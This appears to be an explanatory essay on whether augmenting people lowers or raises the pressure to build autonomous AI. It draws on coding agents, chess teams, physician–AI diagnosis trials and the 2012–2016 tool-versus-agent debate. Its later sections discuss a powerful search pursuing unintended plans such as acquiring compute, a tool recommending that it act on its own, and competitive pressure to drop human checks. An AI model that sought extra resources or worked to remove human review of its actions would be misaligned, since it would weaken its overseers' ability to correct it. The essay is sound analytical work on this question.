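# Does augmenting human thinking reduce or increase the pressure to build autonomous AI?

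## What augmentation and autonomy mean, and how pressure to build can be observed

Human augmentation is the use of technology to make people better at tasks they still do or direct. Autonomous AI is given a goal and carries out the steps itself, with little or no human input. Engineers have worked towards both since the early decades of computing. How the two affect each other is disputed. Better-equipped people may leave less work for autonomous AI, or they may build it sooner and find more uses for it.

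GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, gave programmers first an augmenting tool and then an autonomous one. On 29 June 2021 it launched a preview of Copilot, which read the code a programmer was writing and suggested the next line or a whole function (GitHub, 2021). The programmer could take or ignore the suggestion. In May 2025 GitHub released a preview of a coding agent under the same name (GitHub, 2025). A programmer assigns the agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and turns to other work. According to GitHub, the agent starts a virtual machine, copies the project into it, writes the code and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes for a person to review.

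GitHub's *From pair to peer programmer* presents the agent as the next stage of the assistant, but this is a vendor's account of its own product line. It doesn't establish what programmers would have asked for if they had never had the assistant, so we can't tell from it whether four years with the assistant made them want the agent more or less.

### Assistants, agents and the models behind them

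An AI assistant, or copilot, suggests, drafts or answers while a person decides each step. Tool AI is a wider term for AI that answers or computes on request and does not act on its own. An agent is an autonomous AI system in the sense above. Delegation means handing an agent a whole task instead of working through it together.

Developers and researchers define "agent" differently, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used systems, offers a practical test. To be included, a system had to make at least three tool calls (requests to other software, such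 as a web search) by itself, work from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things on a computer.

Automation is technology that takes over a task that a person used to do. Whether a use of AI counts as automation or augmentation depends partly on how large a task we consider. By automating some typing, Copilot's suggestions augmented programmers, who still decided what the program should do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sorted millions of conversations with Claude into five patterns. Two counted as automation. In one, the user gives an order and takes the result ("format this document"). In the other, the user keeps pasting error messages back until the code runs. The three augmentation patterns were refining a draft together, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check work that the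 user had done. The researchers could not see what happened after a chat ended, so a user who ordered a finished text and then rewrote half of it would count as automating.

The same model can serve as an assistant or as an agent. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* describes a menu in a popular code editor that lets the programmer switch between these roles. In "ask" mode, Copilot answers questions without changing the code, which makes it tool AI. In "edit" mode, it rewrites the files that the programmer picks and shows every change before saving it. In "agent" mode, it plans the steps, chooses the files, runs commands and applies its edits without waiting for approval, though it still flags risky commands. A programmer can give it a written description of a project and have it write the first version of the program.

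Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) generalize this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic effect of generative AI in the United States, and the model, tools, computer and request stay the same across five levels of autonomy. At the first level, the user plans and does the research while the system offers search terms, summaries and code completions. At the second, the system drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At the third, the system leads and consults the user about preferences and sources. At the fourth, the user only approves, and at the fifth, the user only observes.

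Usage records offer some support. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. It found more autonomy in Claude Code, its agent product, than in its chat and office products, even when the same model, Sonnet, did the work. The gap was 0.26 points. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office products but one human prompt in Claude Code. People who open an agent product probably intend to delegate, so the product's design may not explain the whole gap.

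Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some definitions also require autonomy. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do not require autonomy in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured over ten abilities such as reasoning and memory, and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. An AI that only answered questions could meet their definition. A person can therefore want very capable AI without wanting autonomous AI, and evidence about the first wish is not necessarily evidence about the second.

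### Three families of augmentation

AI tools, such as assistants, decision aids, translation and search, are the most widely used kind of augmentation. A brain–computer interface connects a person to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Biological enhancement works on the body itself, for instance through drugs or the genetic selection of embryos. Writers who hope for a large and lasting increase in people's own problem-solving ability, through genetics or implants, call this increase human intelligence amplification.

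There are two reasons to keep the evidence on these families separate. First, AI tools run on the same models as agents, so improving an assistant often improves agents too, while implants and genetic selection have much less in common with either. Second, the families take effect at different speeds. A company can release a new model to its users in a day, but a child born after genetic selection needs two decades or more to become a researcher.

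### Substitutes and complements

A better bicycle can take some passengers away from a railway and bring it others. A commuter who lives five kilometres from the office may cycle all the way and stop buying train tickets. For this commuter the bicycle is a substitute for the train, meaning that an improvement in one lowers demand for the other. A commuter who lives fifty kilometres away may start taking the train because they can now cycle to a station that was too far to walk to. For them the bicycle is a complement, because improving it raises demand for the train. The overall effect on the railway is the sum over all commuters, so it can't be determined from the bicycle alone.

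Augmenting people may reduce or increase demand for autonomous AI. If an assistant lets a programmer finish all the work her employer needs, the employer has less reason to pay for an agent. But if the assistant helps her write clear instructions and check code quickly, she may be able to manage five agents when she could not have managed one without it.

*The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), distinguishes augmentation from automation by how machines affect workers. Augmentation makes the machine a complement to the worker, so an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Automation makes the machine a substitute for the worker. This distinction doesn't settle how augmentation affects autonomous AI, because a bulldozer that complements its driver may still raise or lower the demand for one that needs no driver. Brynjolfsson's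 example of the jet engine shows that the obvious answer can be wrong. Jets let each pilot carry many more passengers per hour, which might have reduced the number of pilots, but air travel grew so much that airlines employed more of them. Economists have since built cost models of when firms assist workers and when they automate their tasks.

### What pressure consists of and how it shows

Pressure to build is the combined strength of the commercial, military, scientific and political reasons to develop autonomous AI. A firm may expect to save wages or sell a product. An army may fear that a rival's machines will react faster than its own officers. Researchers may want help with problems too large for them, and governments may want growth or security. Brynjolfsson adds that a human ability makes a convenient research target because people already prove that it is possible, and that managers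 find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business.

Observers can judge the strength of a reason to build autonomous AI only indirectly, from spending, work handed over to AI, research, statements and political action, and each of these can mislead.

Investment is easy to count, but it is hard to attribute to either augmentation or autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The same model families power chat assistants, so money spent on training them supports both. Investors may also back things that the people doing the work do not want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers which of 844 tasks they would like AI to take over, and matched the tasks to companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Of those matches,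 41% were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate. But employers set the budget and may pay for agents that no employee asked for, and that demand is also part of the pressure to build.

The share of work that people delegate is closer to behaviour, but it mixes what users want with what a product makes easy. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) classed 77% of business use through the company's programming interface as automation, against roughly half of use in its chat product. The share can also miss people who would like to delegate but do not. The ten occupations in which Shao and colleagues found the strongest desire for automation made up only 1.26% of Claude chats in the winter of 2024–25, though this may be partly because some of those occupations have few workers. Growth in use, by contrast, can suggest a rise in desire that has not happened. *Agentic Much?* (2026)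 documents a rapid spread of coding agents on GitHub from March 2025, but usable products had only just appeared, and people can start using a product because it has become available or cheap, without wanting it more than before.

Research effort has risen steeply. Staufer and colleagues counted more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Some of that increase is probably relabeling, because researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Company surveys have the same problem. The consultancy McKinsey found that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025, but an experiment may be one team's trial. Staufer and colleagues also caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

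Developers' stated motives are evidence of what they want others to believe, and sometimes of what they want. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The first of the document's three goals is an automated AI researcher. The two statements are compatible, since Altman and Pachocki want that system to stay steerable and work alongside people, but quoting only one would misrepresent the company's direction. They also write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape, which suggests that a developer can feel pressure its leaders would not choose. Stated priorities can also change. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that new principles from Altman put less weight on AGI than the 2018 Charter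 did, but this doesn't show how much AGI research the company does.

Political demand for autonomous AI shows in budgets, military orders, laws and speeches. A government can restrict AI agents in hospitals while its army buys them, so these signs can conflict. A minister who calls for national leadership in AI may also be repeating what companies have lobbied for. If so, counting both the speech and the lobbying counts the same reason twice.

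### Compared with what?

By most of these signs, pressure to build autonomous AI has grown since 2021, and AI assistants have spread over the same years. This does not show that assistants raised the pressure, because the underlying models also improved and would have made agents more attractive even if nobody had sold an assistant. The effect of augmentation is the difference between the actual pressure and the counterfactual, which is the pressure there would have been at the same date without augmentation. Suppose that pressure stood at 10 on some scale in 2021 and at 50 in 2025, but would have reached 60 without assistants. Then assistants lowered the pressure by 10, although it grew fivefold while people were using them.

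No one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers estimate it from similar cases. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) matched GitHub software projects that had begun to accept code from agents with projects of similar age, activity and programming language that had not. They then compared how the output of each group changed. They used the change in the matched group to estimate what would have happened to the first group without agents, and took the difference between the two changes as the estimated effect of the agents.

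In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI assistant use, agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by about 36%. In 117 projects that had used assistants first, the rise was about 3%. Taken at face value, this means assistants substitute for agents, because they had already provided much of the benefit an agent could offer. But the projects with assistants were more popular and busier, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the work of reviewing changes may have held them back. The group was also small, and given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%.

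A larger problem is that every project in both groups had adopted agents, so the study cannot show whether having an assistant made adoption more likely. It estimates how the same project would have done without the agent, but the question about pressure requires estimating what it would have done without the assistant. Output also doesn't measure demand, because a team that gains little from today's agent may lose interest or ask for a better one.

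Augmentation could lower the pressure to build autonomous AI in three main ways:

- People with better tools may already meet the needs that would otherwise have created a market for agents.
- If each hour of human work yields more, human work costs less per result, and replacing it saves less.
- A working example of augmentation gives funders, voters and governments an alternative to back.

It could raise the pressure in five:

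- Sales of assistants bring in money that developers can spend on agents.
- Records of how people use and correct assistants can become training data for agents.
- People who are in the habit of accepting an AI system's suggestions may hand over whole tasks more readily.
- Better-equipped AI researchers may produce capable agents sooner, and a product within reach attracts more money than a distant one.
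- When tools work faster than people can read and approve the results, people become the slow step, and taking them out of the process saves more time.

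## 1960 onward: human–computer teams, and how long they outperform the computer alone

J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, recorded how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once calculated for several hours to put six sets of experimental results into the same form, then needed only seconds to compare them. He admitted that a sample of one proved little, but he based the plan in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) on these findings. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between, fast enough to keep up with a person's train of thought.

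Licklider did not expect this partnership to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to "machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. He based its length on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range too wide to be much of a forecast. Still, he saw no conflict between building better tools for people and expecting machines to surpass human abilities.

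Licklider also described some large control systems of the 1950s that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The operators did the work that had proved infeasible to automate. He did not call this a partnership, because the people were there to help the machine.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave no date by which computers alone would outperform human–computer teams. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force, he treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use as a single system, so better training or notation could matter as much as a better machine. A 1963 abridgement, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, described the aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to solve it. Engelbart wanted to begin with programmers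 and the researchers who built such systems, since each improvement would help them make the next one. The same process can lead towards autonomous AI if the people with the better tools are building agents, but Engelbart was not proposing that.

### One office paid for both

In October 1962 Licklider became the first head of the computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. The office funded time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once and get answers while they were still thinking about the question. It also funded Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the mouse and linked documents in 1968, and early AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie. At the Stanford Research Institute, ARPA funded both Engelbart's group and Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements.

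Augmentation and AI research shared a funder, but this is weak evidence that augmentation advanced AI from the start, because an office that backed every promising kind of computing would also have funded both. AI research was older than the office, and ARPA might have paid for it even if nobody had thought of human–computer partnership.

Time-sharing is better evidence. Researchers have to run an experimental program, find its mistakes and run it again, and on older systems they could wait hours for each run. Interactive computers shortened that cycle for everyone, including AI researchers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had proposed time-sharing at MIT in 1959, so interactive computing was partly something AI researchers wanted for their own work. The history supports the claim that tools made for people also made AI research easier, though nobody can say by how much. There is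 no sign in these years that success with the tools made ARPA lose interest in thinking machines, but so little of either worked yet that ARPA had little reason to choose between them.

### Chess from 1998

Chess offers the longest record of what happens to a human–computer team as the computer improves. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. The following year Kasparov beat the grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. A month later, in June 1998, the two drew 3–3 in León, Spain, in a match of what Kasparov called advanced chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggested that computers could reduce the differences between players, though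 six games are very few. Because no computer played alone, it did not show whether a person and a computer together played better than the computer would have by itself.

The website Playchess ran a fuller test in 2005 with a "freestyle" tournament, open to people, computers and any combination of the two. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose national ratings were 1,685 and 1,398, while a grandmaster usually has 2,500 or more. They ran three computers at once, and in the final they beat a team that included a grandmaster. Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, also did worse than people with ordinary machines. Yet that same month Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world, by 5½ to ½.

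So a person far weaker than the machine can still add something to it. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' success to a better process for questioning their computers and deciding when to make one look deeper. They contributed very little chess knowledge. But part of their advantage may have come from having three computers, and this was only one tournament.

The human contribution later shrank, but people disagree about when it ended. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over* (2013), still described freestyle teams as better than computers alone, while others were already arguing that the best programs had caught up. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament mixed teams won 53 games and unaided programs 42. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each kind entered and how many games they drew. In December 2017 AlphaZero, a program that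 had taught itself chess, beat the leading conventional program. After that, and once conventional programs had adopted similar methods, few people still claimed a general human advantage. Estimates of the date therefore range from about 2013 to the late 2010s, which means the teams' lead lasted some fifteen to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, close to Licklider's guess.

Chess programs are now rated far above people. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, while leading programs are rated above 3,600 on lists where programs play one another. Both use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points below an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. For a gap of 700 points, that is less than 2 points in 100 games. The gap is only approximate because the two lists are separate. It also compares a person with a program,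 while the disputed comparison is between a program alone and the same program with a person's help. Freestyle tournaments rarely isolated the person's contribution, because entrants chose their own software and hardware. Correspondence chess allows computer help and still has human champions, but everyone there plays with a computer and nearly all games at the top now end in draws, so a title does not prove that the winner would beat a program playing alone.

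### When the person helps

Chess has fixed rules, complete information and a clear result, and programs can practise against themselves without limit. Few jobs are like that, so other fields might keep their human–computer teams longer, or lose them for different reasons.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from very different tasks, they expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI in each experiment by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

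That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with a loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and the same screen for different tasks. In recognizing birds from pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

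If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the team is right in a share *p* + *c* − *s*, where *c* is the share in which the person corrects an error and *s* is the share in which the person spoils a right answer. With the birds, corrections exceeded spoiled answers by 17 points, and with the hotel reviews they fell short by 4. *c* cannot exceed 1 − *p*, so a more accurate AI leaves the person less to correct. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the person can correct at most one, and spoiling one right answer cancels that gain.

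Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The two amateurs of 2005 are an exception, since they were poor at chess but good at managing chess computers. It may be possible to teach that second skill separately, but showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level had no significant effect on the team's results.

The meta-analysis's findings may not apply to all human–AI teams. In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments assigned each side separate parts of the work in advance. About 85% of the results concerned choices from a fixed list. In open-ended tasks such as writing, the teams did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. The meta-analysis also excluded any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, where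 a team might be most useful. Nearly all of the experiments predate today's models.

### Doctors with and without AI

The most direct comparisons since then come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

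The result became well known, but the conditions favoured GPT-4. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians had to write their own, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a system once or never. Clinicians had also written the case summaries, so someone had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warned against taking their result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

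A better way of working together closed much of the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians on the same pool of cases, with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate. The AI gave its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and listed where they disagreed. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87% in the detailed results (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either team's score. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's view, and fell in 12.

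So the design of the collaboration matters, and a team's poor performance in one trial doesn't prove that the person adds nothing. But even in this trial, the physicians did not visibly improve on the AI. The trial also gives some evidence of demand for AI assistance, since the share of physicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after an hour with it. Everett and colleagues did not ask about handing diagnosis over to the AI.

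The models improved while researchers were improving the teams. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, tested decisions about treatment and next steps. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared scores from that trial with those of a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview. Physicians had scored a median of 34% with ordinary sources and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone had scored 42%. The newer model alone scored 86%. No physician had worked with o1-preview, so the difference between 41% and 86% combines the effect of removing the physician with the effect of using a much better model.

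The best-known recent results have the same gap. Brodeur and colleagues also had two senior physicians and the model o1 diagnose 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department, using the patients' records. With the information available when patients first arrived, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 66% of cases, and the physicians did so in 54% and 48%. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The study did not test physicians working with o1, and Brodeur and colleagues called for research on how people and models work together.

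On 22 October 2026 Microsoft announced a larger comparison in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which turns 304 difficult published cases into simulations that open with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI must ask questions and order tests, and a second model reveals only the findings requested. This removes one advantage GPT-4 had in 2023, because the system has to decide for itself what to find out.

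MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. References thus raised physicians' scores on the hard cases by 14 points. It would be useful to know how much access to MAI-DxO would have raised them, but the published comparison was with individual physicians, and EconoTimes mentions no group that used the system. The planned follow-up at a Boston hospital does not seem to include such a group either. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

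Two screening trials have the opposite omission, as neither had a group in which the AI worked alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, AI that highlighted suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. These are clear gains over people working without AI, in real patients. A colonoscopy trial could hardly include an AI-only group, since somebody has to guide the instrument.

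| Comparison | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 (Brodeur and colleagues) | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, collaborative GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Emergency arrivals, o1 (Brodeur and colleagues) | 48% and 54% | no such group | 66% |
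| Complex simulated cases, MAI-DxO (EconoTimes) | 36% | none reported | 83% |
| Breast cancers found per 1,000 women (Sánchez) | 5.0 | 6.4 | no such group |

### If the person adds nothing

In the three comparisons that have all the groups, physicians with AI never beat the AI alone. All three used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models are much stronger, so by the arithmetic above a physician has less to correct, but none of these studies measured a physician working with one. They therefore don't establish that doctors add nothing to current AI at diagnosis, though good evidence that doctors add something is also hard to cite.

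Averages can also hide what people contribute. Licklider gave people the job of handling improbable events because many kinds are possible, and together they are common. Six written cases contain few such events. A doctor who changes nothing in a thousand ordinary cases and prevents one disaster may be worth having, but only a very large trial would show it.

If a good trial found that the person contributed nothing to performance on some task, the case for keeping them would have to rest on accountability or control. Sánchez notes that when a clinician decides, an identified, licensed individual is responsible, whereas responsibility for an AI system's decision is spread across its developers, the hospital and the users. A patient can want someone to answer for a decision even if that person did not make it more accurate. This argument doesn't weaken as the AI improves, although the accountability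 of a doctor who signs whatever the system produces is mainly a formality.

A person kept on the team to stop bad decisions has to notice them first, and working with AI may make people worse at that. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they got used to working with it. The study was a before-and-after comparison at a few centres, so other changes could explain the drop. In another study, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had training in AI.

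The handover point affects the pressure to build autonomous AI because it changes an employer's reasons for keeping a person involved. While a doctor and an AI together diagnose better than the AI alone, a hospital that removes the doctor gets worse diagnoses. Once the AI alone does better, the hospital pays for the doctor's part in diagnosis only because of law, insurance or trust, and it has a reason to look for a way to avoid that cost. That reason may be weak, because the team may still be good enough, and if the doctor has to be there anyway to examine and treat the patient, removing them from the diagnosis saves little.

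Where there is no doctor, the performance of a human–computer team matters little, because the alternative to autonomous AI is no diagnosis. Screening for diabetic eye disease is close to this situation. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 patients in which an autonomous system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, with no specialist checking the images at the point of care. The results met the targets agreed with the US regulator, which did not require the system to outperform a specialist who used AI.

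## 2012 to 2019: the argument that tools will be turned into agents

Hospitals and chess players can decide task by task whether to keep a person involved. In the 2010s, a small group of writers on AI risk asked whether very capable AI in general could remain something people consult, or whether its users would turn it into something that acts. Most of them were mainly concerned with safety, but some of their arguments were about cost and competition, which bear directly on the pressure to build autonomous AI.

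### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the debate in May 2012 by explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent with goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

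According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given the data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually write the calculation separately and leave out the execution. He thought this would probably work for AGI too, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

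But if only the last step is missing, it is easy to add, so whoever owns a good tool of this kind already has most of an agent. Karnofsky had heard the argument that teams would choose agents to gain power before their rivals. He answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was proposing a way to resist the pressure without denying that it exists.

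Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He doubted that a tool could make its reasoning clear enough for a person to judge. The full explanation of a move by Deep Blue, for example, is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. Review by a person who has to take the plan on trust adds delay but not much protection.

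Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally leaves the decision to people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input because those are the ones they deal with. In most other cases, he argued, human advice costs too much or adds too little. He regarded programs that rely on human help, such as hybrid chess programs, as exceptions, found mainly where AI cannot yet do something people can.

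These examples show that people stop approving actions that are routine and well understood. They are weaker evidence that people will stop approving treatment plans or military operations, where a mistake does far more harm than a badly used block of memory. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, argued that an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. In such work each result can change the next step, so a person who approves every step has to keep returning to approve the next one.

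In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how he would use a tool. The program would print a plan and answer questions about it, and people would examine the plan and carry it out by other means. They would repeat this until they trusted the program, "at which point more automation may be called for". His original essay had already suggested that programmers could stop reviewing data-collection steps that had proved reliable. So even the strongest advocate of tools described how they could become agents. If buyers behave as he proposed, good tools raise the demand for agents by giving people a reason to trust the software.

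### Bostrom's comparison

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four designs for AI far more capable than people. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to pursue goals. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes on the book, that all four could more or less emulate one another, and that they differ in how people would keep control of them but not in what they can ultimately do.

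Bostrom considered whether special-purpose software might remove the need for general AI. He thought not, because a modern economy has too many tasks to write a program for each, and some would change before programmers had covered them all. Software that could learn new tasks would therefore have a great advantage. This is a reason to want general AI, but not necessarily autonomous AI, since a general system could be limited to answering questions.

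Bostrom's argument about autonomy concerned safety. To solve hard problems, a system has to search through a huge number of possible solutions, and it may also have to plan that search. A powerful enough search might produce plans nobody intended, such as acquiring more computing power first. He cited a real experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Since agent-like behaviour might emerge in a tool by accident, Bostrom suggested it could be better to build an agent on purpose, with goals its programmers can inspect.

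The oscillator shows that a search can meet the literal terms of a request in a way nobody expected, but not that a tool will start to pursue goals. Still, Bostrom's conclusion adds a reason to build agents that is unrelated to customers, because a developer who accepts it might choose an agent for safety.

*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes another route. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. The AI could recommend this without deceiving anyone, and the recommendation might even be correct.

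Grace added the economic argument that Bostrom had mostly left out. In *Superintelligence 16* she wrote that if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate every part of a decision. The strength of that pressure depends on how often the AI needs a person. In *Superintelligence 15* she pointed out that a daily check-in might cause little delay, while requiring a person to understand every choice the AI made would slow it down enormously.

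### Gwern's argument, premise by premise

The fullest statement of the case is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern. It argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence. The first five premises below make up the economic half of the argument, and the next two the technical half.

1. People want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that.
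2. If a person has to approve each step, the process can't run faster than the person.
3. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing them speeds up the process more.
4. As the AI gets more accurate, the person finds fewer errors to correct and may eventually cause more than they correct.
5. In markets and in war, users who remove the person outcompete users who don't.
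6. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.
7. A system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments learns faster and gives better answers.
8. Therefore people will tend to prefer agents, and a world that relies on tools will not stay that way.

Premises 2 and 3 rest on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. The speedup never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* gets. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading decision, so even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed.

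The clearest mechanism in this debate by which improving a tool makes people want an agent is that human checking takes up more of the total time as the tool gets faster. If an AI system takes 50 minutes to draft a report and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50. If a better system drafts the report in one minute, dropping the check cuts the total from 11 minutes to one. The check costs ten minutes of wages in both cases, but with the better system, a rival who skips it is eleven times as fast. That may be decisive for a trader but irrelevant to an office that needs one report a week. The pressure to drop the check would also not grow if the better tool shortened the check enough.

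Gwern supports the economic half of the argument with cases from several fields. In chess, mixed human-computer teams began to lose games because of human mistakes such as misclicks. High-frequency traders could not have many people in their decision process. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that those pilots were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. Speed or volume matters unusually much in these fields, so they show the pressure at its strongest.

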